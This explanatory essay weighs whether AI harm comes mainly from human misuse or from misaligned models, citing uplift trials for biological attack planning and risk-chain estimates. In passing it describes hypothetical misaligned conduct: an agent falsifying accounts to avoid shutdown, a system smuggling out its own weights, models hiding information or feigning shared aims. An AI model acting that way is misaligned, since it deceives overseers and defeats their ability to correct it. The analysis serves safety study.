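# Human operators as the source of danger from knowledgeable AI models that act poorly on their own

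## Knowledge, agency and the two ways a model can lead to harm

A large language model is a computer program that, after training on a very large body of writing, produces text by predicting what comes next, one fragment at a time. That writing covers medicine, law, chemistry, computer code and most other subjects, so the chatbots that companies released from late 2022 onwards could answer questions in all of these fields, often well. They were much worse at completing long pieces of work on their own. Models had broad knowledge a few years before they could act dependably without help. This knowledge-first order suggests that, in the years between, serious harm from AI would come mostly through people who used a model to do damage.

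Such a person is an operator, someone who directs a model towards a goal and supplies what the model lacks. The term covers both students with essays due and fraudsters.

### Knowledge and agency

A model's knowledge is what it can correctly state, explain or advise when asked. Its agency is its ability to pursue a goal over many steps, acting and correcting errors without a person directing each one. Neither term implies that the model is conscious or wants anything.

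A model's knowledge of how to run a small shop can far exceed its ability to run one. A chatbot of 2023 could explain that a shopkeeper should find out what customers like, buy it wholesale and charge more than it cost. *Project Vend* describes how Anthropic tested the ability to run a shop in 2025, when its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a self-service shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model had a starting balance, web search, a way to keep notes, control over prices and a chat channel to its customers. People from Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shop for an hourly fee.

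The shop lost money, although the model found suppliers quickly enough, including two for Dutch specialities. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drink that cost $15 online, quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up. It also failed to keep to the right policy after stating it. When an employee pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic staff made little sense if 99% of the customers were Anthropic staff, the model agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

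Anthropic attributed many of the errors to missing scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and link many steps together. For a second phase, described in Anthropic's later *Project Vend* report (2025), the engineers switched to newer models, displayed the purchase cost of every item, and prompted the agent to look up prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The agent still needed people to carry boxes and get it out of trouble. For example, it was ready to agree to a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, which a 1958 US law forbids, until a staff member intervened. Agency is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on the surrounding software as well as the model.

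### Misuse, misalignment and accidents

A model can lead to harm because a person intends it, or because the model itself pursues something nobody asked for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) classifies risks by who, if anyone, has bad intent. The paper, from Google DeepMind, focuses on very capable future systems, but its classification applies to AI in general.

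In misuse, the user deliberately directs the system to do harm that its developer does not want, as when a hacker gets a model's help in attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, as when a model gives confident answers that stand up to human checking although the model knows they are wrong. The paper uses "knowingly" very broadly, to include a bias that training has instilled as a sort of instinct. In mistakes, which Google DeepMind (2025) called accidents in its announcement of the paper, the system does not know that its output will cause harm. For example, an agent running a power grid overloads a line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and systems, where changing any single one of them would not have prevented the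 harm.

In short, misuse is harm that a person intends and uses a model to bring about, and misalignment is a model pursuing ends that neither its developer nor its user intended. The made-up payment account in Anthropic's shop was an accident. If a customer had used the shop to sell stolen goods, that would have been misuse, and if the agent had falsified its accounts so that nobody would close the shop, that would have been misalignment. (Neither happened.)

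*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, uses a wider definition of misalignment that covers any departure from what developers or users intended, even advice to walk to a car wash. It places these cases on a scale, with ordinary errors at the bottom. Above them is strategic behaviour, such as hiding information to reach an assigned goal, which experimenters have produced in staged tests. At the top would be a lasting objective incompatible with human control, which no study has yet demonstrated in a deployed model. The narrower definition treats ordinary errors as accidents and reserves "misalignment" for the cases that worry people most.

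The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Against misuse, Shah and colleagues recommend training models to refuse harmful requests, monitoring for suspicious use, and restricting dangerous capabilities to vetted users. Against misalignment, they recommend better supervision during training and, in case that fails, treating the model as an untrusted insider whose access must be limited. Ordinary testing addresses much of the risk of accidents.

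Preventing misalignment does not by itself prevent misuse, because a model that faithfully does what its user wants will also do it for a user who wants something terrible. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think that in principle an alignment method need not do so. The two dangers can also combine. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a criminal to smuggle out its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model.

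### What a harmful project needs

To do serious damage, a person needs a motive, knowledge of how to do it, a plan, persistence through weeks of setbacks, materials, and the manual skill to use them.

A chatbot of 2023 could supply a lot of knowledge and, unlike a textbook, could answer follow-up questions at any hour. It also made things up, and a reader with no training in the field had trouble telling when. Developers trained chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, so a given person could not necessarily get a model to explain everything it was able to. A chatbot could also help with planning up to a point. It could draft or criticise a plan, but when events departed from the plan, the operator had to come back, report what had gone wrong and ask again. The operator had to supply the persistence, since the conversation stopped when the person stopped typing. The operator also had to supply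 the motive and to buy and handle any materials, which the chatbot had no way to do.

How much such a helper adds depends on what the operator already has. Someone who is determined and good with their hands could gain a great deal if they lack only the knowledge, but even an excellent explanation does very little for someone who would give up after the first failed attempt.

### How researchers measure uplift

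Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than comparable people do without it. The comparison group usually has internet access, because much of what a chatbot explains is also on the web and shouldn't count as the model's contribution. The term is used in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 proposal for common standards, notes that the research organisation RAND applies "uplift" to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK AI Safety Institute applied it to help for bad actors, and that OpenAI has applied it to differences between versions of a model.

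The usual design is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, which attempt the same task. One group can use the model and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. The assignment is random because people who choose to use a chatbot may already be keener or more skilled, and would then do better even without it.

In an invented example, forty people who have never repaired anything each get an afternoon to fix a broken dishwasher. In the internet-only group 4 of 20 succeed, and in the group with a model 8 of 20 do. The success rates are 20% and 40%, so the ratio is 2. But with so few people, chance could have put two or three handy ones in the same group. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that captures the true ratio 95% of the time over many repeated trials. The standard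 calculation uses the logarithm of the ratio, whose standard error here is √(1/8 − 1/20 + 1/4 − 1/20), or about 0.52. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e raised to 1.96 × 0.52, about 2.8, gives an interval from 0.7 to 5.6.

That interval includes both 1, which would mean that the model made no difference, and 5, which would be a very large effect. With ten times as many people and the same success rates (40 of 200 against 80 of 200), the interval would shrink to between 1.4 and 2.8, and chance alone would be a poor explanation for the difference.

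A trial's power is its probability of detecting a real effect of a given size. Suppose the model doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%. A trial with 20 people in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about three times in ten, while one with 100 in each group would find it nearly nine times in ten. A small trial that reports "no significant uplift" is therefore weak evidence that there was none. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin et al., 2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, asks researchers to state plainly what their trial has the power to show.

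*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, a dissenting 2025 methods paper based on a trial with volunteers, concludes that pursuing statistical power makes no sense for studies of this kind, and that a rich description of how people's behaviour changes is more useful. This is sensible advice for learning how a model helps, but it leaves open how much more often people succeed, which is the figure a regulator or developer would most want.

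Even a big trial can give a distorted result. McCaslin and colleagues point out that search engines now have AI built in, and control participants can also use a chatbot at home or get tips from friends in the other group. This makes the groups more alike and tends to move the measured ratio towards 1. Pay matters too, because a bored volunteer is a poor stand-in for a committed attacker. The ratio also doesn't show the starting point, so a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both count as a doubling.

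Some trials measure time instead of success. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Participants had eight hours to make a piece of software run faster, using one of two Claude models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The comparison group had an older model rather than just the internet, so this figure doesn't measure the gain over having no AI.

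### From chatbots to agents

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and for the next two years most people used language models as chatbots. Agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task, existed in that period but failed too often to be of much use until 2025.

METR's "time horizon" gives a rough measure of the change. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa and colleagues (2025) timed human experts on a set of tasks, then estimated the task length, in expert time, at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The time horizon was around 110 minutes for o3, an OpenAI model from April 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR added that August. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster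 than the experts did.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the horizon had reached about 12 hours by early 2026, for Claude Opus 4.6. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR was running out of tasks long enough to be difficult for the model. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 with a harder set of tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which covers that update, reports that the best models now complete software tasks that take an expert about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

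These are mostly well-defined tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the group's standard for its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that at an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 33 times longer than those OpenAI records in its internal work. That gap is a good reason to distrust extrapolation to messy jobs, but it does not change the measured result on software, where a day's work is now within reach.

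Progress in running shops has been slower. Andon Labs went from having AI manage an office refrigerator to having it manage whole stores and cafés. When one café needed a barista, Fortune (2026) reports, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers, so an agent can get physical work done by hiring people. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days in late 2026, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

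## The argument that risk moves from misalignment to misuse

Spelled out, the argument that the main danger lay with the person at the keyboard goes like this:

1. Serious deliberate harm takes capability, a plan, an understanding of how other people will react, and a motive.
2. These don't all have to be in the same place. A person can supply whatever a model lacks.
3. Language models gained broad knowledge a few years before they gained dependable agency.
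4. Some people want to do serious harm but fail, or never try, for lack of knowledge that a model could give them.
5. A model that can't complete long tasks unaided can't do much harm in pursuit of ends of its own.
6. Therefore, in the years between, more serious harm comes from misuse than from misalignment.

The conclusion leaves out accidents, which can happen without a bad motive or much agency. The history of chatbots supports the claim that models gained knowledge before agency. The claim that lack of knowledge is what holds back would-be attackers is much less certain, and much of the disagreement is about it.

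### Carlsmith's three properties

In this argument, a person can supply what the model lacks. By contrast, *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI* (2025), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, considers how AI that lacks nothing might permanently disempower humanity. The dangerous systems it describes have three properties. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, engineering or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives, guided by a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

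A system with all three would have a reason to seek power, because money, computers and freedom from interference help with almost any goal. Unlike a leaking nuclear reactor, it would also work against attempts to stop it.

A human could supply the planning and strategic awareness that an AI lacks. The stock example of a misaligned system is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which converts everything within reach, including people, into more of them. Without planning or strategic awareness, it would only be very good at production. But an ambitious owner could break a plan to seize power into steps, set the machine to work on each, make the judgement calls in between and keep the plan hidden. Everyone else might end up about as badly off as in the original example.

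Something similar has happened on a small scale without AI. The computer worm Stuxnet, which most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Its strategy came entirely from the people behind it, through years of planning and intelligence work.

Nick Bostrom made a related point in *Superintelligence* (2014) about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Even an oracle that worked exactly as intended would give great power to its operator, who might not use it for the common good. *Symbiosis not alignment as the goal for liberal democracies* extends this worry to any highly capable system that always tries to do what its operators want, and concludes that somebody would almost certainly exploit such power catastrophically in time. "Almost certainly" seems too strong, since the likelihood depends on how long the power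 lasts and whether anyone can check it, but the danger doesn't require any fault in the machine.

The chatbots of 2023 were far weaker than these imagined systems. Even those that could pass a medical exam did not outperform the best humans at anything that brings power, so they lacked advanced capability in Carlsmith's sense. A person directing a superhuman AI researcher might conceivably take over a country, but with a well-read, error-prone assistant the same person could write a better scam or, at worst, carry out an attack that would otherwise have been too difficult. The argument supports a claim about global catastrophe only for models much stronger than those most people used when the gap between knowledge and agency was widest.

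Agency without broad knowledge is also possible. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, could work towards a win over a couple of hundred moves but had no knowledge of anything else. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, had broad knowledge but little ability to pursue a goal over many steps. Neither could have taken over anything, but only GPT-4 could have given much help to someone who wanted to harm others.

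### Ability and motive

If the operator has to supply the motive, it matters how many people have one and whether they also have the skill. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei writes that someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a stable personality and a lot to lose, and so is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of strangers. A disturbed loner might want to, and can carry out a school shooting, but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or release a plague. Ability and motive may therefore be negatively correlated. A model that could guide an ordinary person through a difficult process over weeks or months, as technical support helps someone fix a computer, would break that correlation.

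There are exceptions. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, evaded the FBI for nearly twenty years. The biodefence researcher Bruce Ivins seems to have been behind the anthrax letters of 2001. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. It also tried to make biological weapons, under a member trained in virology, but failed. Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which looks like evidence against a negative correlation between skill and motive. Amodei answers that if an attack demands great skill, those who succeed will be skilled, however rare the motive is among skilled people. That explains the skill of successful attackers, but it wouldn't explain a high level of education among people who tried and failed.

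The argument depends less on the negative correlation between ability and motive than it first appears. Suppose that in a country of 100 million adults, 10,000 people could carry out a terrible attack and 1,000 would like to. If ability and motive were unrelated, the expected number of people with both would be 0.1. If people with the ability were only a tenth as likely as everyone else to have the motive, it would be about 0.01. Now suppose that a model gave the ability to one in a hundred of the people with the motive. Ten people would then have both, a thousandfold increase from 0.01. Breaking the correlation accounts for a factor of ten. The remaining factor of a hundred comes from the larger number of people with the ability, and would occur even if ability and motive had been unrelated from the start.

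All of these numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many people actually want to carry out an attack. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to technological limits, and says that large numbers of people and groups would be motivated to attack if the technology were widely available. The historical record can't settle this, because attacks would have been rare whether many people wanted to carry one out and couldn't, or hardly anyone wanted to.

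Amodei thinks the best objection to the worry about biological attacks is that bad actors don't do everything a model makes possible. A biological attack may infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't suit many violent people's military fantasies. It could also take months, and most disturbed individuals may lack the patience. Killers also seem to copy one another. Serial murder was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common later, with no change in technology to explain the switch.

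Amodei replies that this is weak protection. Motives can change for no obvious reason, ideologically motivated terrorists are often patient (as the September 11 hijackers were), and an extremely rare motive has to occur only once. He does not expect an attack as soon as one becomes widely possible, but he worries about the total risk across millions of people and several years. This is a reasonable way to think about a rare disaster, but the size of the risk then depends on a tiny probability for each person that nobody has measured.

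### The risk chain

A risk chain models harm as a series of steps that must all succeed. In its simplest form, the expected harm per year is

R = N × a × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) × H

where N is the number of potential attackers, a is the fraction of them who make an attempt in a given year, p₁ to pₙ are the chances of getting through each step, and H is the harm if every step succeeds.

Sandberg and Nelson (2020) used a chain of this sort in *Who Should We Fear More* to work out what kind of attacker would be behind a biological disaster. In their model, power is distributed very unequally, with many weak actors and a few strong ones, and an actor's chance of success at each step rises with power along an S-shaped curve. They found that the perpetrator is likely to be powerful, even though weak actors are far more numerous. But as the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more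 likely perpetrators.

For example, suppose there are 1,000 weak actors for every strong one, and that at each step a weak actor has a 20% chance of success and a strong one 90%. With six steps, a weak actor's chance of completing them all is about 0.006% and a strong one's is about 53%, so a success is about eight times more likely to come from the strong actor than from the 1,000 weak ones combined. A model that makes a step almost certain to succeed has the same effect as removing it. With three steps, the chances are 0.8% and 73%, and a success is about eleven times more likely to come from the weak actors.

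Sandberg and Nelson also found that when the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one most limits what actors can achieve. This matters for a model that supplies only knowledge. Suppose 10,000 people might attempt some attack, and one in a thousand of them does so each year, which makes ten attempts a year. Each successful attack kills 1,000 people.

| Step | Chance without a model | Chance with a model |
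|---|---|---|
| Finding out what to do | 20% | 80% |
| Making a workable plan | 50% | 50% |
| Getting the materials | 20% | 20% |
| Doing the practical work | 5% | 5% |
| Avoiding arrest beforehand | 50% | 50% |
| All five | 0.05% | 0.2% |

Without a model, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds, which works out to one attack every 200 years and an average of five deaths a year. With the model, there is an attack every 50 years and an average of 20 deaths a year. The risk quadruples even though the model helps attackers with only one of the five steps. Further gains in knowledge would add little, since even a perfect explanation would raise the average to only 25 deaths a year. A model that instead raised the success rate of the practical step from 5% to 80%, without helping on any other step, would raise the average from 5 deaths a year to 80. Later sections cover trials and cases that provide evidence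 about which steps models improve.

Multiplying the averages assumes that the steps are independent, and they probably aren't. Suppose that of every ten attackers, one is trained, already knows what to do, and has a 50% chance of doing the practical work. The other nine are untrained. One of them finds out what to do, but none can do the practical work. The averages are the same as before, 20% for knowledge and 5% for practical work, but now the trained attacker causes all of the harm, about 25 deaths a year. A model that gave the untrained people perfect knowledge would add no harm, because the people who lacked knowledge also lacked skill. So we can't tell from better answers to written questions alone how much the risk has risen, or whether it has risen at all.

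Real estimates account for this by treating different groups of people separately. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation GovAI, does so for one narrow threat, an epidemic started deliberately by an individual or a very small group. It divides potential attackers into about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. It estimates that without AI help, about 20%, 1% and 0.1% of these groups respectively could make a virus in a laboratory. In a hypothetical future where AI helps with both laboratory work and attack planning, these estimates rise to 40%, 11% and 1%.

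After allowing for people whom the authorities would stop, the number who could engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The yearly chance of such an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15% to about 1.0%, because most of the newly able people belong to groups that are less likely to try. Expected deaths rise from about 2,000 to 14,000 a year. Righetti's 90% ranges for the yearly chance are very wide, at 0.02% to 1.4% without AI and 0.15% to 13% with it. The ranges overlap, but this doesn't mean that AI makes no difference, because much of the uncertainty, such as how many people would ever try, affects both estimates alike. Six subject experts and five people with outstanding forecasting records estimated a median rise from 0.1% to 0.6%.

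These estimates seem to conflict with the claim that skilled people rarely have the motive. Of those able to make a virus, Righetti estimates that about 0.3 per million biologists would try in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million other graduates and 0.01 per million of everyone else. Both positions could be right if biologists are less likely than others to want to kill people, but more likely to think of a virus if they do. In that case, someone who gets the ability from a chatbot may not choose to use it, and risk would rise less than ability. In the scenario with AI help, Righetti doubles the attempt rate for the two less specialised groups, based on judgement rather than measurement.

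### What it means for the risk to "move"

People who say that the risk moves from misalignment to misuse may mean that misuse comes earlier, makes up a larger share of the total risk, or deserves more effort. They may also mean that misalignment has become less likely. The argument supports some of these claims much better than others.

*Loss of Alignment is not the High-Order Bit for AI Risk*, an essay that discusses GPT-4 as a future system, predicted that people would misuse each new model well before any model was capable enough to be dangerous on its own. It cited the example of image generators. OpenAI had stopped DALL-E users from making pornography or pictures of famous people, and when Stable Diffusion, a comparable but open model, appeared, those were among the first things people made with it. This example supports the claim about timing best.

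Misuse can come to account for most of the risk without any fall in the risk from misalignment, so misuse's larger share is no reason to worry less about misalignment. Suppose that misuse and misalignment are each expected to cause 10 deaths a year. If deaths from misuse then rise to 90, misuse's share goes from 50% to 90%, but misalignment still causes 10 deaths. Even if deaths from misalignment also doubled to 20, misalignment's share would fall from 50% to 18%.

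How much effort each danger deserves depends on what the effort would achieve. If another million dollars could prevent either 1% of those 90 misuse deaths or 20% of the 10 misalignment deaths, it would save 0.9 lives if spent on misuse and 2 if spent on misalignment, so it should go to misalignment, the smaller problem. *Alignment is not all you need* sets out a similar view, that existing measures, such as those that stop bioterrorists today, can deal with most misuse, whereas people have worked on misalignment for years and still aren't sure how to solve it. *Loss of Alignment* favours more investment in misuse, partly because its author expects that a system that resists a cunning user's harmful commands would almost certainly avoid unintended harm too. A commenter objected that this has the difficulty backwards, because developers must be able to control a system before they can make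 it reliably refuse harmful commands, and must then also deal with the people giving the commands.

The argument gives almost no reason to think misalignment has become less likely. A model with little agency can do little on its own, so anyone who expected scheming AI agents in 2023 should have lowered their estimate for that year. That is not evidence about the agents of 2027, whose behaviour depends on how developers train them. Amodei's essay treats misalignment as a real and separate risk, and discusses misuse only after supposing that developers have solved misalignment.

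*Loss of Alignment* argues that the danger of misuse lowers the risk from misalignment. The Future Fund, a philanthropic organization, had put the chance of an existential catastrophe from loss of control at 15% if developers built AI with general human-level ability by 2070. The essay replied that humanity must first survive the misuse of weaker systems, and its author put the unconditional risk well below 5% in discussion. To lower the risk from 15% to 5%, some combination of disaster, a halt to research and safety gains from fighting misuse would have to remove two-thirds of it. One commenter pointed out that misuse could prevent the later danger only if it was itself a catastrophe on that scale, and doubted that weaker systems could cause one. This is a good objection, because misuse such as fraud can be a very serious problem without making anyone safer from misaligned AI.

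### When misuse means instructing an agent

Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a short talk based on research at OpenAI. People use AI systems directly while they are tools, but once the systems are agents, misusing one will mostly mean telling it to go off and do something. If a criminal tells an agent to take control of a company's accounts, and another agent decides to do so unprompted, the two episodes may look identical after the criminal's instruction. Ngo doubts that this instruction is the right basis for classifying threats.

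Much of the technical work on misalignment and misuse also overlaps. Monitoring AI behaviour requires similar infrastructure to monitoring users. Testing whether a model is only pretending to share its developers' aims resembles looking for a backdoor, a hidden trigger planted to change the model's behaviour. A covert message that one AI uses to set off bad behaviour in another resembles a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safety training.

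Ngo thinks that for governments, the size of the actor matters more. Most of the worst biological weapons have probably come from states, which will have powerful AI in any case. People usually focus on terrorists who might build these weapons with openly available models, and conclude that developers should keep models closed. Someone worried about states might want more open models, because they help defenders. Ngo suggests talking about "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AI systems that try to grab power illegitimately, regardless of who is in charge within them.

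*Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* criticizes a related distinction. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people would accept some risk of it in return for a large personal benefit. Neither "accident" nor "misuse" describes a company that knowingly takes a reckless gamble, because "accident" makes the result sound unforeseeable and "misuse" brings to mind a supervillain.

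Ngo is right about agents, but the objection is weaker against a claim about the years before agents worked well. A chatbot's user gave hundreds of instructions during a long project, and at each one the model could refuse or the developer could notice. Even with agents, the first instruction deserves attention because it is often the easiest place to intervene. Police can arrest a person and a company can close an account, whereas with a misaligned agent there may be no malicious customer to find. The idea of a misaligned coalition also fits some harms poorly. Someone who uses a model to cheat pensioners wants money, and isn't trying to seize power in any ordinary sense.

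### Other objections

The period when models were knowledgeable but acted poorly on their own was always going to be temporary. It has largely ended for software tasks, where the best models can now do about a week of an expert's work. The argument that misalignment is a minor danger relied on weak agency, so it doesn't hold for models with strong agency. The reasons for worrying about misuse have, if anything, become stronger. An agent can supply the persistence that Amodei's disturbed loner lacks, and one person can do more by directing many agents than by holding conversations with a model. Attackers have already used agents to do much of the work in some computer intrusions.

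One could also treat a person and a model working together as a single agent. Between them they have capability, planning and strategic awareness, so Carlsmith's account would then apply to the pair without revision. Victims would be harmed just as they would by a misaligned model, but other people would have more ways to respond. A person who steers a model has to give instructions, move money and buy things, which leaves records that investigators can follow. That person is also subject to laws that have dealt with dangerous people for centuries, while nobody has comparable experience with misaligned machines.

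Critics also say the argument describes ordinary dual-use technology, meaning technology with both beneficial and harmful uses. Chemistry textbooks and aeroplanes also help people with bad intentions, and neither is banned. Defenders answer that AI is unusually broad (the same model can advise on fraud, software and biology), that copies cost almost nothing, and that models keep improving. The point about copying applies most strongly to models that anyone can download, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can still block a user or withdraw the service.

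An earlier warning also gives reason for scepticism. Amodei quotes the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned about 25 years earlier that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put mass destruction within reach of individuals and small groups. No individual has yet released an engineered plague. That may be because knowledge was never the main obstacle, or because until recently nobody had an expert available to explain what went wrong.

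Finally, the danger of misuse is not evidence against the danger of misalignment. If alignment turns out to be easy, misuse will be a large part of the remaining risk, but if it turns out to be hard, the world would be at risk even without terrorists. Misuse that could threaten everyone would also require very powerful models, which may be dangerous on their own. The two problems do compete for limited money and attention. Because alignment work may make misuse easier, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also call for making models robust, for control methods that limit what an AI system can do, and above all for good governance.

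## Trials in which people wrote biological attack plans

Researchers can't let volunteers attempt a biological attack, so they have tested whether a chatbot would help by asking people to write attack plans, some with a language model and some without. Experts then grade the plans. This tests whether a model helps with the parts of the risk chain that involve finding out what to do and making a workable plan, but not with getting the materials or doing the practical work.

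### The first trials, 2023 and 2024

In the earliest exercise, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), Soice and colleagues had students with no scientific training ask chatbots in a classroom how someone might cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had named candidate pathogens and outlined how a person might obtain one. This showed that chatbots would discuss the subject with non-scientists, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot, and the students might have found as much with a search engine.

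RAND then ran a trial with a comparison group, which Mouton, Lucas and Guest describe in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (January 2024). Small teams playing attackers had up to seven weeks to plan an attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023, with the usual safeguards in place. Teams with one model scored slightly lower than the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly higher. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, compare ten earlier studies with their own trial. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) They count 15 teams in RAND's trial and give a p-value of 0.64, which means that if the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap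 at least as large as the one observed 64% of the time.

With only 15 teams, though, RAND could have missed a considerable effect. Even with the teams split as evenly as possible, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the model improves the average plan by about 1.6 standard deviations. An improvement that large would lift a typical plan above about 94% of those written without a model.

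OpenAI published a larger trial the same month, in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the average accuracy of answers by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for testing several measures at once, which makes a false positive more likely.

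The experts seem to have gained more from GPT-4 than the students did, but OpenAI had given the experts a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. The gap could reflect expertise, the ordinary version's refusals, or chance.

Anthropic's 2024 trial of Claude 3 had 30 expert participants in three groups, according to Gupta and colleagues, and also found no significant uplift.

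### Trials with stronger models

Anthropic began to report much larger effects in 2025. Its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed list of steps. People with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the control group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures (errors that would make the project fail).

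Gupta and colleagues give the ratio of scores as 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. Each group had only eight to ten people. Anthropic presents the result as evidence about non-experts but does not describe the participants' training. The ratio also compares marks rather than chances of success. Since nobody can score above 100%, a ratio of 2.53 means that the control group averaged less than 40%. If the control group had averaged 60%, the ratio could not have exceeded 1.7, however good the model was.

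Anthropic describes two exercises with Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from 2026, in the model's system card (the developer's published report on its tests and safeguards). The participants were biologists with PhD-level training but no background in weapons or biodefence. In one exercise, they had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus, using a method already in the scientific literature. This tested specialised knowledge rather than the ability to plan an attack. Graders marked the protocols on a 96-point scale and checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

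The 12 people with Mythos Preview averaged about 0.64 of the available marks, about 1.7 times the 0.37 averaged by an internet-only control group. The difference was statistically significant. The card covers two internet-only groups, of 6 and 11 people, from trials with different deadlines, so the ratio depends somewhat on which group is the baseline. Protocols written with Mythos Preview had 4.3 critical failures on average, compared with 6.6 for the ten people who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

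Anthropic also had the model write five protocols as an agent, without a human participant. The protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, and all scored at or above the middle of the range for people using the model, so the biologists added little to this exercise.

In the other exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological attack. Graders judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they considered the results similar to those from earlier models.

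### The largest trial

Gupta and colleagues ran a much larger trial of a pre-release model for Amazon and found no comparable effect in biology. Of the 527 participants, 139 worked on a biological scenario. They had taken at least one relevant college course but had no biology degree. Each imagined being a lone attacker with $7,500 who wanted to harm at least 100 people at a public event.

Forty-nine people used the model from the start, and 90 had a search engine instead. The next day, 45 of those 90 revised their plans with the model. The researchers counted uplift as "material" only if the model significantly improved some measure of quality, by at least a tenth of its scale, both for people starting from nothing and for people revising a draft. Biology did not meet this standard. Neither did the chemical or nuclear scenarios, and only the radiological one did. (Amazon then added safeguards,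 and the model no longer met the standard when the researchers tested it again.)

Comparing 49 biology plans with 90 would usually detect an improvement of about half a standard deviation, while RAND's trial would have needed one three times as large. The correction for multiple measures makes detection somewhat harder, and the standard is strict enough that the model could have provided some real help without meeting it. Even so, the comparison would probably have detected an effect as large as the one Anthropic reported for Opus 4. Amazon's model may have been less useful for this task, or people with one biology course may have benefited less from it than other participants would have.

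### Novices with Beam and Kimi K3

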